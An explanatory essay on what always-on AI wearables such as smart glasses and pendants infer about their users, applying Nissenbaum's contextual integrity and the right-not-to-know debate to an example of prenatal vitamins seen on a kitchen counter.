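# What Always-Watching AI Assistants Should Infer and Say About Their Users

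## What an always-watching assistant perceives, infers and says

An ambient-perception assistant is an AI assistant that takes in camera, microphone, location or other sensor data continuously or for long stretches, without a request each time. Companies build them into glasses, pendants, wristbands, phones and home devices. The data is interpreted by a model, often a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The assistant can answer questions about the surroundings, keep notes of conversations, set reminders or offer advice.

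Over a day, the sensors also pick up much that the user never told the assistant. A camera used to help someone cook also records the letters on the kitchen table, and a microphone used to take notes at a meeting also records the phone call from a clinic afterwards. A model can often use such material to work out an unstated fact, which is something true or probable about the user that the user has not told the assistant, such as a pregnancy, an illness, a religion or a home address. Attribute inference means working out a personal characteristic from data that does not state it. Errors and indiscretions matter most when they involve sensitive attributes, which are characteristics whose exposure can bring serious harm or discrimination, such as health, religion, sexuality or ethnicity.

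Much of the public argument over smart glasses concerns strangers caught on camera. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that wearers have a different problem, because the glasses capture whatever they look at. People whose jobs involve observing others, such as doctors and shop assistants, learn which observations to mention and which to keep to themselves. Designers have to build some version of that judgment into an assistant.

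### How these assistants differ from a chatbot

Someone who types to a chatbot chooses what to share. The chatbot may guess the writer's age or mood from the wording, but it has only the text and any attached files, and it usually says nothing until the next message.

Smart glasses can collect much richer data, including what the wearer sees and hears, eye movements, head motion and physiological signals (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026, *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*). Running a large model on all of that would quickly drain the small battery in a pair of glasses, so some makers split the work. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how two products, the Xiaomi AI Glasses and the RayNeo V4, do this. A very low-power chip runs all the time and checks for movement and for a wake word, the spoken phrase that starts the assistant. The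 main processor sleeps until the system detects an intention of the wearer or an event in the surroundings. The glasses then do the light processing themselves and leave the heavy reasoning to cloud servers. "Always on" can therefore mean different things for different parts of the device. A motion sensor may run all day while the camera opens for a few seconds at a time, and the main processor may wake without a request from the wearer.

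An assistant's sensors capture what the user wants help with, but they also pick up incidental context, which is anything the user did not mean to show, such as an object in the background. A chatbot user can crop a photo before sending it, but this is rarely possible with egocentric video, which is filmed from the wearer's point of view. The camera turns with the wearer's head, and the model usually receives the images before the wearer has looked at them.

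An assistant that follows events can also speak first. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026), a TechCrunch article, describes the Friend pendant, which listens constantly and may message its owner unprompted, for example to wish them luck before an interview. Unless the owner told the pendant about the interview, the system has to pick it out of overheard talk, store it, and choose when to send the message. Unprompted help saves the user effort, but Yuan and colleagues warn that it can also "interrupt attention, expose sensitive context, or act on uncertain intent".

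Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, put the workings of such a device into a formula. Without the terms for battery, heat and other practical limits, it reads:

(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q)

On the right, o stands for the recent stream of observations (pictures, sound, motion, location, gaze), s for what the system has already stored about the situation and the wearer, and q for the wearer's intent. On the left, y is the feedback the wearer sees or hears, s′ is the updated store, and α is any action the system takes, such as setting a reminder or calling another service. A chatbot fits the same formula, with o nearly empty and q typed by the user. For glasses, Zhang and colleagues let q be either explicit or inferred, so the system may be guessing what the wearer wants.

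The formula also shows how little the wearer can check. The system can change s′ without changing y, which means it remembers something without mentioning it. Inference happens inside F and appears on the left side only if it changes one of the outputs, so a wearer who hears an ordinary answer can't tell what the model inferred while producing it.

### Devices on sale or announced in late 2026

Meta's Ray-Bans turned smart glasses into a mass product. EssilorLuxottica, Meta's eyewear partner, reported sales of 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, according to *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN article carried by KSL. Yuan and colleagues list a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones and two speakers in the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta. The 2025 Meta Ray-Ban Display adds a sixth microphone and a display for one eye. Wearers can take photos and video, or ask the assistant about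 what is in front of them, and it answers using an image of the scene.

Meta widened its range of devices at its Connect conference in September 2026. *Everything announced at Meta Connect 2026* (Holt, 2026) lists new Aviator-style frames, and *Meta unveils lightweight VR glasses and camera-free AI glasses at Connect 2026* (Aouf, 2026) describes an audio-only Ray-Ban with no camera. Meta also showed the Muse Charm, which *Meta Connect 2026* (Ubergizmo, 2026) describes as a standalone handheld AI companion about the size of an Apple Watch.

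Google's competing glasses run its Gemini assistant. Samsung engineered them, and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed the frames. Google opened pre-orders on November 12, 2026, when Izadi (2026), its head of glasses and headsets, posted *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*. The glasses launch on December 10, starting at $395 with Warby Parker frames and $449 with Gentle Monster frames. Warby Parker's shop page, *Intelligent Eyewear Glasses & Sunglasses*, lists a 12-megapixel ultra-wide camera, open-ear speakers and up to nine hours of battery life. The wearer says "Hey Gemini" to get directions, a translation or a photo. The microphones favor the wearer's voice by default, Pogorelec reports. A second version, with a small display in the lens, will come later, according to Dezeen's *Google and Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear frames by Gentle Monster*.

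Pendants and clip-on recorders mostly have no camera and listen for much longer. Amazon bought the startup Bee in 2025 and in October 2026 began selling the Bee Frontier, a soft band worn on the wrist or clothing. It also announced the Bee Eclipse, which attaches magnetically to the back of a phone, but gave no release date (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*). According to Forristal, a Bee records everything it hears unless its owner presses the mute button. It turns the recordings into transcripts and a daily summary, and learns the owner's routines so it can write reminders. Siegler (2026), in *Bee Here Now*, is impressed by how much the device does for $75 and suspects that few people understand what is coming.

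Two smaller products go further in interpreting what they hear. Omi, worn as a necklace or taped to the side of the head, listens constantly and runs its owner's conversations through ChatGPT to remember context and give personal advice. Friend, a pendant sold as a source of emotional support, recognizes its owner's tone and mood. Its owner buys it so that it will infer things nobody has said.

Pins have had a harder time. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) lists them among the forms device makers are trying, but Siegler thinks Humane's pin, the best-known early one, failed because it was roughly ten times too complicated.

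The Bee, Omi and Friend fit the definition of an ambient-perception assistant best, since they pick up sound for hours without being asked. Glasses fit it to the extent that their sensors run between requests. A pair that captures a single image when the wearer asks a question is a borderline case, though that image may contain as much incidental context as an hour of sound. Reuters reports that always-on cameras and microphones are among the features that make AI wearables useful but could also put buyers off.

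### An illustration: vitamins on the counter

Suppose someone wearing camera glasses stands in the kitchen and asks for dinner ideas. The camera shows rice, vegetables and, at the edge of the picture, a bottle of prenatal vitamins. The wearer has never mentioned a pregnancy. The request is realistic, since a CNN reporter trying Google's glasses asked Gemini for a mocktail recipe from a list of ingredients on a table.

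The assistant could ignore the bottle and suggest anything that goes with rice, including sushi. It could leave out raw fish without saying why, since doctors in many countries tell pregnant women to avoid it. It could also ask the wearer a question or offer congratulations.

How good each of these is depends partly on how strongly the bottle suggests that the wearer is pregnant, and it is weaker evidence than it seems. The vitamins may belong to a partner, a flatmate or a visitor. People also take them while trying to conceive and after a birth, and someone who has recently miscarried may still have the bottle out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.6 chance that the bottle is the wearer's and a 0.7 chance that its owner is currently pregnant. The chance that it belongs to a pregnant wearer is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. On those numbers, an assistant that congratulated every such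 wearer would be wrong more often than right, and it would be cruel to congratulate someone who had just miscarried.

Leaving out the fish is a less serious mistake, since a wearer who is not pregnant only misses a sushi recipe. But the wearer does not learn that the assistant has made an assumption, so they cannot correct it, and it may affect other answers.

Some questions reveal more than others. Disclosure granularity is how precise a statement is. A location, for example, can be given as a country, a city or a street address. In the kitchen, the assistant could ask "Is there anything you'd rather not eat?", "Shall I leave out raw fish?" or, most precisely, "Are you pregnant?" The first question may be enough for planning dinner, and it reveals nothing about the bottle.

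If a guest is in the kitchen, whether they hear the assistant depends on the hardware. Google's glasses play its voice privately in the wearer's ear, according to Dezeen. *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the new Friend pendant has a speaker. Even with a private earpiece, the guest would hear the wearer's replies, because someone using voice-controlled glasses would normally answer aloud, and the guest could learn a great deal from a reply like "No, not any more."

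Without a camera, the assistant would not see the bottle, but it might still detect the pregnancy. A pendant that records someone saying "the scan is on Thursday" could make much the same inference from audio.

### Six separate decisions

Asking whether the assistant "should know" about the pregnancy lumps together several choices that a maker or a user can make separately.

| Decision | In the kitchen |
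|---|---|
| To sense | Whether the camera takes in the counter at all |
| To infer | Whether the model goes from the bottle to a pregnancy |
| To store | Whether the picture, or a note of the pregnancy, outlasts the answer |
| To use silently | Whether raw fish drops out of the suggestions with no reason given |
| To volunteer | Whether the assistant brings up a pregnancy that the wearer did not ask about |
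| To disclose onward | Whether anyone except the wearer learns of it |

Allowing an assistant to perceive something does not mean allowing it to draw inferences from it, and allowing an inference does not mean allowing the assistant to say it. One general reason comes from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. The kitchen example gives more specific reasons.

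The request for dinner ideas justifies using the camera to view the counter, but not drawing conclusions about the wearer's body. This boundary is awkward in practice, because a model that reads labels to find the rice will also read the label on the prenatal vitamins. The maker can still control whether the model goes from "there is a bottle of prenatal vitamins here" to "the wearer is pregnant".

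An assistant can discard an inference after using it to answer a question. Storing the inference is more serious because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a user can retry after a wrong answer, while a false memory goes on affecting people long afterwards. Companies already set separate rules for storage and sensing. Google keeps the images behind Gemini questions out of the user's Gemini History, as Pogorelec notes. Owners of Meta's glasses can switch off the storage of pictures from AI questions, but Meta still keeps the voice interactions, and owners have to delete old recordings separately, according to Komando (2026), in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*. Neither arrangement determines what happens to inferences, so a system could delete the photograph of the counter and keep the note "pregnant".

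An assistant can also store first and infer later. With a pendant that records everything, a question months later may prompt an inference that nobody had in mind when the recording began. Advertising tends to blur the line between storing and inferring. When Google previewed its glasses in December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the company as promising both answers about the wearer's surroundings and help to "remember what's important", which takes some inference about what is important.

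Silent use means letting an inferred fact shape an answer without mentioning the fact. A wearer might be glad for the assistant to consider a pregnancy when it suggests food, but dislike it doing so when it answers a question about films or train times. The second case is over-personalization, which means letting a fact about the user shape an answer to which it is irrelevant. Permission to store a fact does not determine which answers the assistant may use it in.

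Volunteering means telling the user an inferred fact that the user did not ask about. People could reasonably want volunteering without silent use, or the reverse, so volunteering is not simply a stronger form of silent use. One wearer would accept a menu with the sushi left out but would rather her glasses didn't mention her pregnancy. Another would want to know what the assistant has concluded before it changes anything.

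Onward disclosure means passing an inferred fact to anyone other than the user, including people within earshot. An assistant can do this by speaking in front of the guest, adding a note to a shared shopping list, or messaging a restaurant about a pregnant diner. The image can also be shared, and the next viewer can draw the same conclusion from it. Komando reports that Meta may let people look at the images behind wearers' questions. CNN reports that Google requires other companies' apps to ask before they use the camera on its glasses. A wearer who agrees has accepted sensing by one more party, but has not yet said whether that party may infer a pregnancy or disclose it.

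## Contextual integrity applied to facts the user never stated

Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, developed contextual integrity to explain why people object to surveillance in public places. A theory that protects only secrets has trouble explaining objections to street cameras or supermarket purchase records, because anyone nearby could have seen the same things. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum argued that every setting has its own norms about information, which people must respect when they gather it or pass it on.

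The article distinguishes norms of appropriateness, which govern what people may reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, which govern where the information may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medical care, where it is appropriate for a patient to describe a physical condition but not a salary. Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, describes the right to privacy as a right to appropriate flow of personal information rather than to secrecy or control. *Privacy*, a section of the online textbook *Bit by Bit*, illustrates the difference with medical records. Many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

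### The five parameters of a flow

A flow is the passage of information from one party to another. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) writes a norm about a flow as a list of five parameters:

(s, r, u, a, t)

Here s is the sender, r is the recipient, u is the subject (the person the information is about), a is the type of information, and t is the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) gives the standard example of a patient who tells a doctor about a health problem. The patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, and the transmission principle is confidentiality, which restricts the doctor from telling others.

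The description identifies senders and recipients by their roles. A recipient's role as a doctor matters because doctors have training and duties that a stranger lacks. Roles belong to contexts such as healthcare, education or commerce, and each context has its own purposes. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, warns against thinking of contexts as places. Two people in a kitchen may be planning dinner or discussing a test result, and different norms apply to each conversation even though a pair of camera glasses records the same room.

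The transmission principle is the least familiar parameter. Examples include consent, notice, legal compulsion and reciprocity. Nissenbaum argues that a street camera removes reciprocity, since the people it films cannot see who is watching them. This is her reply to the common defense that passers-by can see the same things.

Nissenbaum insists on all five parameters because a description that omits one is ambiguous, and she cites survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin as support. For example, "Pregnancy is sensitive information" specifies only the information type. That isn't enough to decide whether an assistant may mention a pregnancy, because it leaves out who would hear about it and on what terms.

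### Judging a practice that breaks the old norms

To evaluate a new practice, Nissenbaum first describes its information flows using the five parameters and compares them with the flows people expect in that context. She presumes that a mismatch is a violation, favoring the established norm because it probably reflects a compromise that society has already worked out between many interests.

The evaluation does not stop there, since a theory that always sided with established norms would block useful inventions and could never criticize a norm. The evaluator compares the old and new practices in three respects:

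- the interests of the people affected, including who gains and who loses
- ethical and political values, such as autonomy, fairness and freedom of speech
- the purposes and values of the context itself

Most privacy debates cover interests and values. Nissenbaum adds the purposes of the context, which she explains using medical confidentiality. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them. Their own health suffers, and other people's may too, which undermines the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning may support telling public health officials about an infectious disease against the patient's wishes, because containing disease is also a purpose of healthcare.

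### When a machine derives the fact

All of this assumes that one party sends information to another. The wearer in the kitchen never told anyone she was pregnant. Her glasses sent a picture of a counter, and a model inferred the pregnancy from the label on a bottle. *Privacy* (2022), a mathematical treatment that differs from Nissenbaum's, defines a flow as information moving between exactly two entities. Under that definition, a model that infers a pregnancy and passes the inference to nobody has not created a new flow.

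Nissenbaum compares the problem to a food chain, in which analysts use lower-order data to produce higher-order data. In her best-known example, the American retailer Target analyzed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Customers may accept that Target has their purchase history and still be shocked that it has worked out that they are pregnant. Writers disagree about which norms should apply to the derived fact.

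#### The norms of the source data carry over

Nissenbaum attributes this view to the data industry. A company treats the data it received in exchange for a service as property it can trade, and holds that further analysis of lawfully acquired data does not compromise anyone's privacy. By this reasoning, a company that may have the picture of the counter may also have whatever it can infer from it.

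In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the Inference Principle, which says that someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells a doctor named Tom that he is on dialysis at home. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys do not work. Smith did not realize anyone could tell this, and did not want Tom to know. Mainz finds it implausible that Tom has wronged Smith. He argues that each step was unobjectionable, so the result should be too, and compares this argument with Robert Nozick's theory that a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just beginning. He adds that merely having a thought does not seem like something that can violate someone's rights.

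The argument is strong in Tom's case but weaker for camera glasses. Smith chose to tell Tom about the dialysis, while the wearer did not mean to show anyone the bottle. Mainz does not say what makes it legitimate to obtain the original information, which is the main point in dispute for incidental context. He also suggests that if Tom had asked about the dialysis to draw a conclusion Smith could not foresee, Tom might have obtained the information by deception, and the principle would not apply. Mainz stipulates that Tom's inference is correct, but a model that draws an inference from prenatal vitamins may well be wrong.

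#### The derived fact has norms of its own

Nissenbaum holds that a derived fact needs its own evaluation, whatever logic or statistics produced it. Suppose the norms allow Facebook to learn a user's sexual orientation only if the user posts it. Facebook would violate those norms if it inferred the orientation from the user's friends. People also share their weight and exercise habits with fitness apps under looser norms than they share a diagnosis of heart disease with a clinic. If someone predicts heart disease from the fitness data, the stricter norms for the diagnosis still apply.

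Nissenbaum's most dramatic comparison is with a fertilizer bomb. Nobody would defend building one on the grounds that each ingredient is harmless. The comparison also supports limiting ingredients because of what they can be used to make. In 2011 the US government proposed to register people who bought large amounts of the fertilizer ammonium nitrate. She sees a parallel in Social Security numbers. The United States restricted their circulation after their role in identity fraud became clear. For glasses, this could mean stricter handling of any picture that shows a medicine label, even if the model never infers anything from it.

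This answer fits the kitchen example better than the Inference Principle does. It explains how a wearer could willingly share a picture of her counter and still object when the company acts on a pregnancy inferred from it. But it works best when the inferred fact is passed to another party. If a company may already hold a fact, the five parameters give little guidance on whether its assistant may use it to choose a dinner menu, a film recommendation or an advertisement.

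#### The theory needs another parameter

Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped formalize contextual integrity, urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for how information is used, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. The parameter would especially help with silent use, because the use can change from choosing food to choosing advertisements while the sender, recipient, subject and information type all stay the same.

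Nissenbaum was also working with Datta and others on a parameter for where information came from, called origin. Another proposal adds time. According to a report on a June 2026 symposium by PrivaCI (2026), a community of researchers who work with the theory, Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi asked 598 people to judge descriptions of AI-generated information. People found flows of information about someone's present more appropriate than predictions about a distant future, especially for major life events. "She is pregnant" and "she will have a child within three years" may therefore need different norms, even if a model infers both from the same bottle.

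Contextual integrity is harder to apply to raw sensor signals. Nissenbaum calls these signals data primitives and compares them to a mark in wet sand, which a passer-by may recognize as a footprint and a tracker may recognize as an escaped prisoner's. Social norms cover things that people understand, such as a diagnosis or a home address, but not the brightness of a pixel or a reading from a motion sensor, even though a model may derive a diagnosis from thousands of such signals. Nissenbaum does not claim to have a solution, but she proposes that companies open these derivations to inspection and be responsible for showing that the derivations do no harm, including to people the model misclassifies.

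In a later paper, *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), Severin Engelmann and Nissenbaum oppose the view that AI can infer everything from everything and that categories such as "health data" are therefore meaningless. They argue that many impressive results come from forcing a complex idea onto data that has little to do with it. In one study, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire and trained a model to predict the results from the colors in their Instagram photos. In another, researchers inferred a type of movement from a phone's motion sensor and then an emotion from the movement, and errors can compound at each step.

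Those studies date from 2017 and 2016. The criticism is a good reason to doubt a device that claims to detect sadness from the way its owner walks, but it has less force against a model that infers pregnancy from the word "prenatal" on a label. That word is obviously connected to pregnancy, though the bottle may be someone else's. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI inference remains a serious privacy problem, and they want regulators to limit recipients, roles and transmission principles as well as types of data.

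### The vitamins under the five parameters

The table applies the parameters to three things the assistant might do. One is onward disclosure, as when the wearer asks the assistant to book a restaurant and it mentions a pregnancy in the booking message.

| Parameter | Silent use | Volunteering | Onward disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The wearer, through her glasses | The company, through the assistant's voice | The company's assistant, writing for the wearer |
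| Recipient | The company that runs the model | The wearer | The restaurant |
| Subject | The wearer, if the bottle is hers | The wearer, if the bottle is hers | The wearer, if the bottle is hers |
| Information type | A probable pregnancy, derived from a picture | A probable pregnancy | A pregnancy, presented as fact |
| Transmission principle | She asked for dinner ideas and gets no notice of the inference | She did not ask to be told | She asked for a table and did not approve the message |

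When an assistant passes a user's data to someone else, the sender can be hard to identify. *CI-Bench* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for AI assistants, treats the assistant as the sender. Participants in the PrivaCI discussion were wary of talking about "agents" in this way, because the word can obscure who is acting and whose interests the system serves. For example, an assistant that writes to a restaurant acts for the wearer, but a company designed it and may keep a copy of the message.

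Silent use most closely resembles a friend who comes over to cook, notices the bottle and quietly leaves out the raw fish. Many people would call that tactful. With the glasses, however, the recipient is a company rather than a friend, so judging silent use requires the three-part comparison. The wearer may get a safer meal, while the company may gain a fact that advertisers would pay for. Her autonomy suffers somewhat because she cannot correct an assumption hidden from her. The device also undermines the purposes of home life if she starts hiding things from her own glasses, as a worried patient hides symptoms from a doctor. On this analysis, silent use is much easier to defend if the company deletes the inference after dinner and uses it for nothing else.

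Telling the restaurant is harder to justify, because people normally decide for themselves whom to tell about a pregnancy and when. That judgment could change if the recipient were her midwife or if she had approved the wording. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which examines AI companies that report users' chats to the authorities, makes the general point that changing even one parameter creates a different flow, which needs its own justification.

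Removing the word "pregnant" from the message may not hide the pregnancy. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which presents a privacy system for AI agents, lists three common ways an agent can leak a fact. The agent may state the fact or give more detail than the task requires, it may reach too wide an audience, for instance through a calendar entry, or it may omit the fact but include enough context for the recipient to deduce it. An experienced waiter could infer a pregnancy from a request for no raw fish, soft cheese or wine. Before the agent acts, the proposed system therefore simulates what each recipient could work out.

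### When the recipient is also the subject

In an ordinary conversation with an AI, the user is usually both the sender of information and its subject. When the assistant volunteers a fact about the user, she is the recipient as well as the subject, and telling someone a fact about herself seems harmless to her privacy.

Contextual integrity still applies when the subject of the information is also its recipient. Nissenbaum cites a rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that lets a provider disclose psychotherapy notes to the patient only with the psychiatrist's approval.

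Volunteering an inference also requires an earlier flow of information to the company. Before the assistant can tell the wearer that she seems to be pregnant, the company's system has to receive the picture and infer the pregnancy from it. If she already knows, only the company has learned something new about her body. The remark may also leave a record, since some companies store voice interactions. Silence would not undo the inference, however, and the remark at least alerts her to it.

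Other people may overhear the assistant's remark or the wearer's answer. *Privacy* treats a leaky channel as creating a new flow of information to each additional receiver. If a guest overhears a remark, it creates two flows, one to the wearer and one to the guest, and a norm that permits the first may forbid the second. The assistant would need to know who is in the room to tell which flows a remark would create.

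The assistant may also guess wrong about whose bottle it is, in which case the recipient of the inference is not its subject. Suppose the bottle belongs to a flatmate who has told nobody she is pregnant. If the assistant congratulates the wearer, the wearer will see the bottle on the counter and realize that the flatmate is pregnant. The assistant will have disclosed someone else's pregnancy while trying to tell its user something about herself.

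### Passive listening as an early test

*Use Case*, a short 2018 case study by Malkin, Wijesekera and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied contextual integrity to home devices that listen all the time instead of waiting for a wake word. It argued that no conversation is simply private, because the same conversation might be suitable for one app and unsuitable for another. A calendar app, for example, might reasonably note that "the scan is on Thursday", while a shopping app should not.

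The case study leaves open how a device can identify the context of a conversation and which transmission principles apply. It also leaves open whether a conversation can belong to two contexts at once, and whether the people in it can disagree about which one they are in. The sentence about the scan could belong to healthcare, family life and scheduling at the same time. A sister on the phone may hear it as something told in confidence, while the speaker is mainly thinking about who will drive.

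The next year, Malkin, Egelman and Wagner (2019) turned to possible designs in a longer paper, *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices*. They observe that permission to use a microphone does not limit what an app may hear or how it may use what it hears. They want controls that depend on what people say. They also compare apps that act silently, such as one that hears a complaint about the milk and adds milk to a shopping list, with apps that answer at once. An immediate answer gives the user a chance to notice that the device was listening when it should not have been.

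To make the problem manageable, the paper assumes that users can trust the manufacturer with everything the device hears, and it covers protection only from other companies' apps. This assumption suits a study of app permissions, but it excludes the recipient that matters most in the vitamins example, because the company behind the assistant infers the pregnancy.

### Objections and replies

There are no long-standing norms for what smart glasses may infer from a user's kitchen counter. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that contextual integrity cannot assess technology that severely disrupts established practices, although the theory claims to cover every new practice. Nissenbaum had conceded part of this in 2019, writing that for mobile health devices it may be impossible to find an established norm for comparison. She held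 that an evaluator can still map the information flows and assess interests, values and purposes directly, and that rival accounts based on social norms do no better. This keeps the theory usable but makes it less decisive, because two careful evaluators can agree on all five parameters and still weigh the interests differently.

In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2024) offers a different defense, arguing that AI developers often detach their systems from the contexts where people will use them and so overlook norms that already apply. This is persuasive for onward disclosure, since the custom of letting people announce their own pregnancies existed long before smart glasses. It is less persuasive for a company's silent use of what it infers, which has no equally clear precedent.

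Companies can also shape the norms. At the PrivaCI symposium, Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which an organization manipulates people's expectations until a questionable flow of information seems normal. If millions of people get used to glasses that comment on their belongings, a maker could cite their habits as evidence of a norm. Apthorpe suggests combining the theory with data minimization, which means collecting only what a stated purpose requires. An assistant doesn't need to draw a conclusion about pregnancy to suggest dinner, whatever wearers have come to expect. But Apthorpe acknowledges that a company can define the purpose broadly. For example, a maker that sells "help with your wellbeing" could argue that it needs almost everything.

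Established norms may also be unjust. Critics could say that they survive because they suit powerful people, and Nissenbaum admits that her picture of a fair compromise may be naive. She hopes that the three-part evaluation will expose an unjust convention as readily as it defends a good one. Suppose a family assumes that a husband should hear of his wife's pregnancy as soon as anyone does. An assistant that followed this norm would tell him, but an evaluation that considered her interests and autonomy would not allow it. Someone has to carry out that evaluation, however, and a system that learns norms from common behavior may only copy them. People may also seem to accept a practice when they are only complying with it. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high school students about classroom software and suggested that some of their apparent approval was really compliance,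 since they had no choice about using it.

Diamantis (2025) argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that a legal test with so many social factors favors the side with more money and experience, usually the company. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that HIPAA already specifies who may receive which health information and what they may do with it. Lawmakers can therefore write several of the theory's parameters into a rule in advance. Where they have not, a wearer who objects to an inference would still have to prove an unwritten norm against a company that can afford more experts.

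## Arguments for speaking up and for staying silent

Contextual integrity can describe the flow of information that a remark creates, but someone still has to weigh what the user gains by hearing it against what they lose. This problem is older than smart glasses, and doctors have argued about it the most because something they notice about a person may be a sign of cancer.

### Reasons to volunteer

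John Stuart Mill imagined a traveler about to cross a bridge that a bystander knows is unsafe. Mill thought the bystander could hold the traveler back long enough to explain the danger, but then had to let him cross if he still wanted to. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, interpret this as something like hypothetical consent, since we can assume the traveler minds falling into the river more than being grabbed by a stranger. An assistant whose camera shows a pan on fire can likewise assume that its wearer minds a fire more than an interruption.

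Health warnings can be just as valuable. In *Kevin's personal story*, from the American Academy of Dermatology, a father recalls that a woman approached him at a wave pool in January 2016, said she was a dermatologist and told him he had a melanoma on his back. She was right, and surgeons removed the cancer at an early stage that March. People who were warned about a mole that proved harmless rarely publish their stories, so the case shows only that such warnings sometimes help a great deal.

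Many dermatologists say they would do the same. In *Trends in unsolicited dermatologic opinions*, Wang, Korta and colleagues (2017) asked directors of training programs and their residents about imagined encounters with strangers. If they saw a possible melanoma in a gym locker room, 94% of directors and 78% of residents said they would speak up. For actinic keratoses, which are rough patches that occasionally turn into cancer, the figures were 3% and 5%. Only 34 directors and 76 residents replied, and the scenarios differed in location as well as lesion, but the gap between the two conditions is very large.

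Honesty is a reason to speak even when nobody's health is at risk, since an assistant that silently acts on an inference hides its assumptions from the wearer. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* (Yom-Tov and Cherlow, 2020) discusses a close parallel, a search engine that can detect signs of diabetes or cancer in people's queries. Without telling users, it could show more pages about diabetes to someone who searches for "constant thirst" and seems likely to have the disease. Yom-Tov and Cherlow suggest that users might not see this as a major change, because search engines already tailor results to location, but users who don't notice the change can't object to it.

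Still, honesty does not require the assistant to announce every inference. Keeping quiet about the vitamins is different from giving a false answer when the wearer asks why the list has no sushi. The assistant could answer truthfully when asked and list its inferences on a settings page, which would address much of the concern without interrupting dinner. This would not help a wearer who never suspects there is anything to ask about.

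### Reasons to stay silent

The assistant may be wrong. Yom-Tov and Cherlow note that a false alarm about health can cause needless stress and unnecessary medical procedures. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* adds that people may treat an uncertain finding as knowledge when it isn't. Its example is someone who gives up hiking after mistakenly concluding that "my genome is not so strong".

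A correct remark may also embarrass the user or tell them nothing new. Bioethics Today's *Diagnosing Art* imagines a stranger commenting on a stigmatized condition someone already knows about and would rather hide. The writer jokes about wearing a full parka in the Texas heat to avoid such encounters.

Remarks about what the camera has seen can also take away the wearer's feeling of being unobserved. This argument for silence needs care because the camera records either way, and a company could use the wearer's comfort as an excuse for hiding how much its device infers. Berkman's *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?* describes a version by the legal scholar Graeme Laurie that avoids this problem. Laurie thinks privacy covers a person's sense of self as well as their physical space, so an unwanted fact about oneself can be an intrusion. On this view, the assistant's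 remark can do harm beyond any done by the recording.

People may also want to know something, but not now or not from a machine. Davies and Savulescu mention patients who would rather hear certain news from family, or choose when to hear bad news. A woman who suspects that she is pregnant may want to take the test with her partner. If the assistant in her glasses raises the subject while she is looking for the rice, she loses that choice.

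### Incidental findings and the right not to know

An incidental finding is a medically important result that a test was not ordered to look for. In Berkman's example, if a scan for one problem shows a possible tumor somewhere else, the doctor does not ask whether the patient wants to hear about it. Genome sequencing made the issue more contentious, because one test can reveal risks for many diseases unrelated to the patient's visit.

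In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories search for a fixed list of dangerous variants whenever they sequenced a patient's genome. Doctors would report the findings without asking patients whether they wanted to know. The list covered 56 genes linked to 24 serious diseases, according to New Scientist's *The Right to Genetic Ignorance* (2013). The College chose conditions for which early treatment helps. Most bioethicists who responded were highly critical. The College retreated and said that patients should be able to opt out before the laboratory receives their sample.

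The critics relied on the right not to know. Article 10 of the *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), a European treaty usually called the Oviedo Convention, entitles people to any information collected about their health but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on human rights and biomedicine* (1997) gives the example of a patient who validly agrees to have a cyst removed without wishing to know what it is. The report also says that national law may allow a doctor to override the right, for instance when the patient can take preventive measures only by knowing about a predisposition, or when other people are at risk.

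Roberto Andorno defended the right not to know in 2004 on grounds of autonomy. As *The Right to Know* summarizes his argument, when people are told something about themselves that they didn't want to know, someone else has made that decision for them.

Opponents find it incoherent to defend ignorance in the name of autonomy, since people need relevant facts to govern their own lives. Davies and Savulescu reply that deciding whether to receive information is different from making the later decisions that would use it. Someone whose parent has Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, knows that their own risk is 50%, can find out what the disease involves, and can make an informed choice not to take the test. Some later plans will be less informed, but autonomy comes in degrees. If autonomy required the test result, nobody at risk in the nineteenth century could have made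 an autonomous decision about the future. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, also argues that people who decline genetic information can still shape their own lives.

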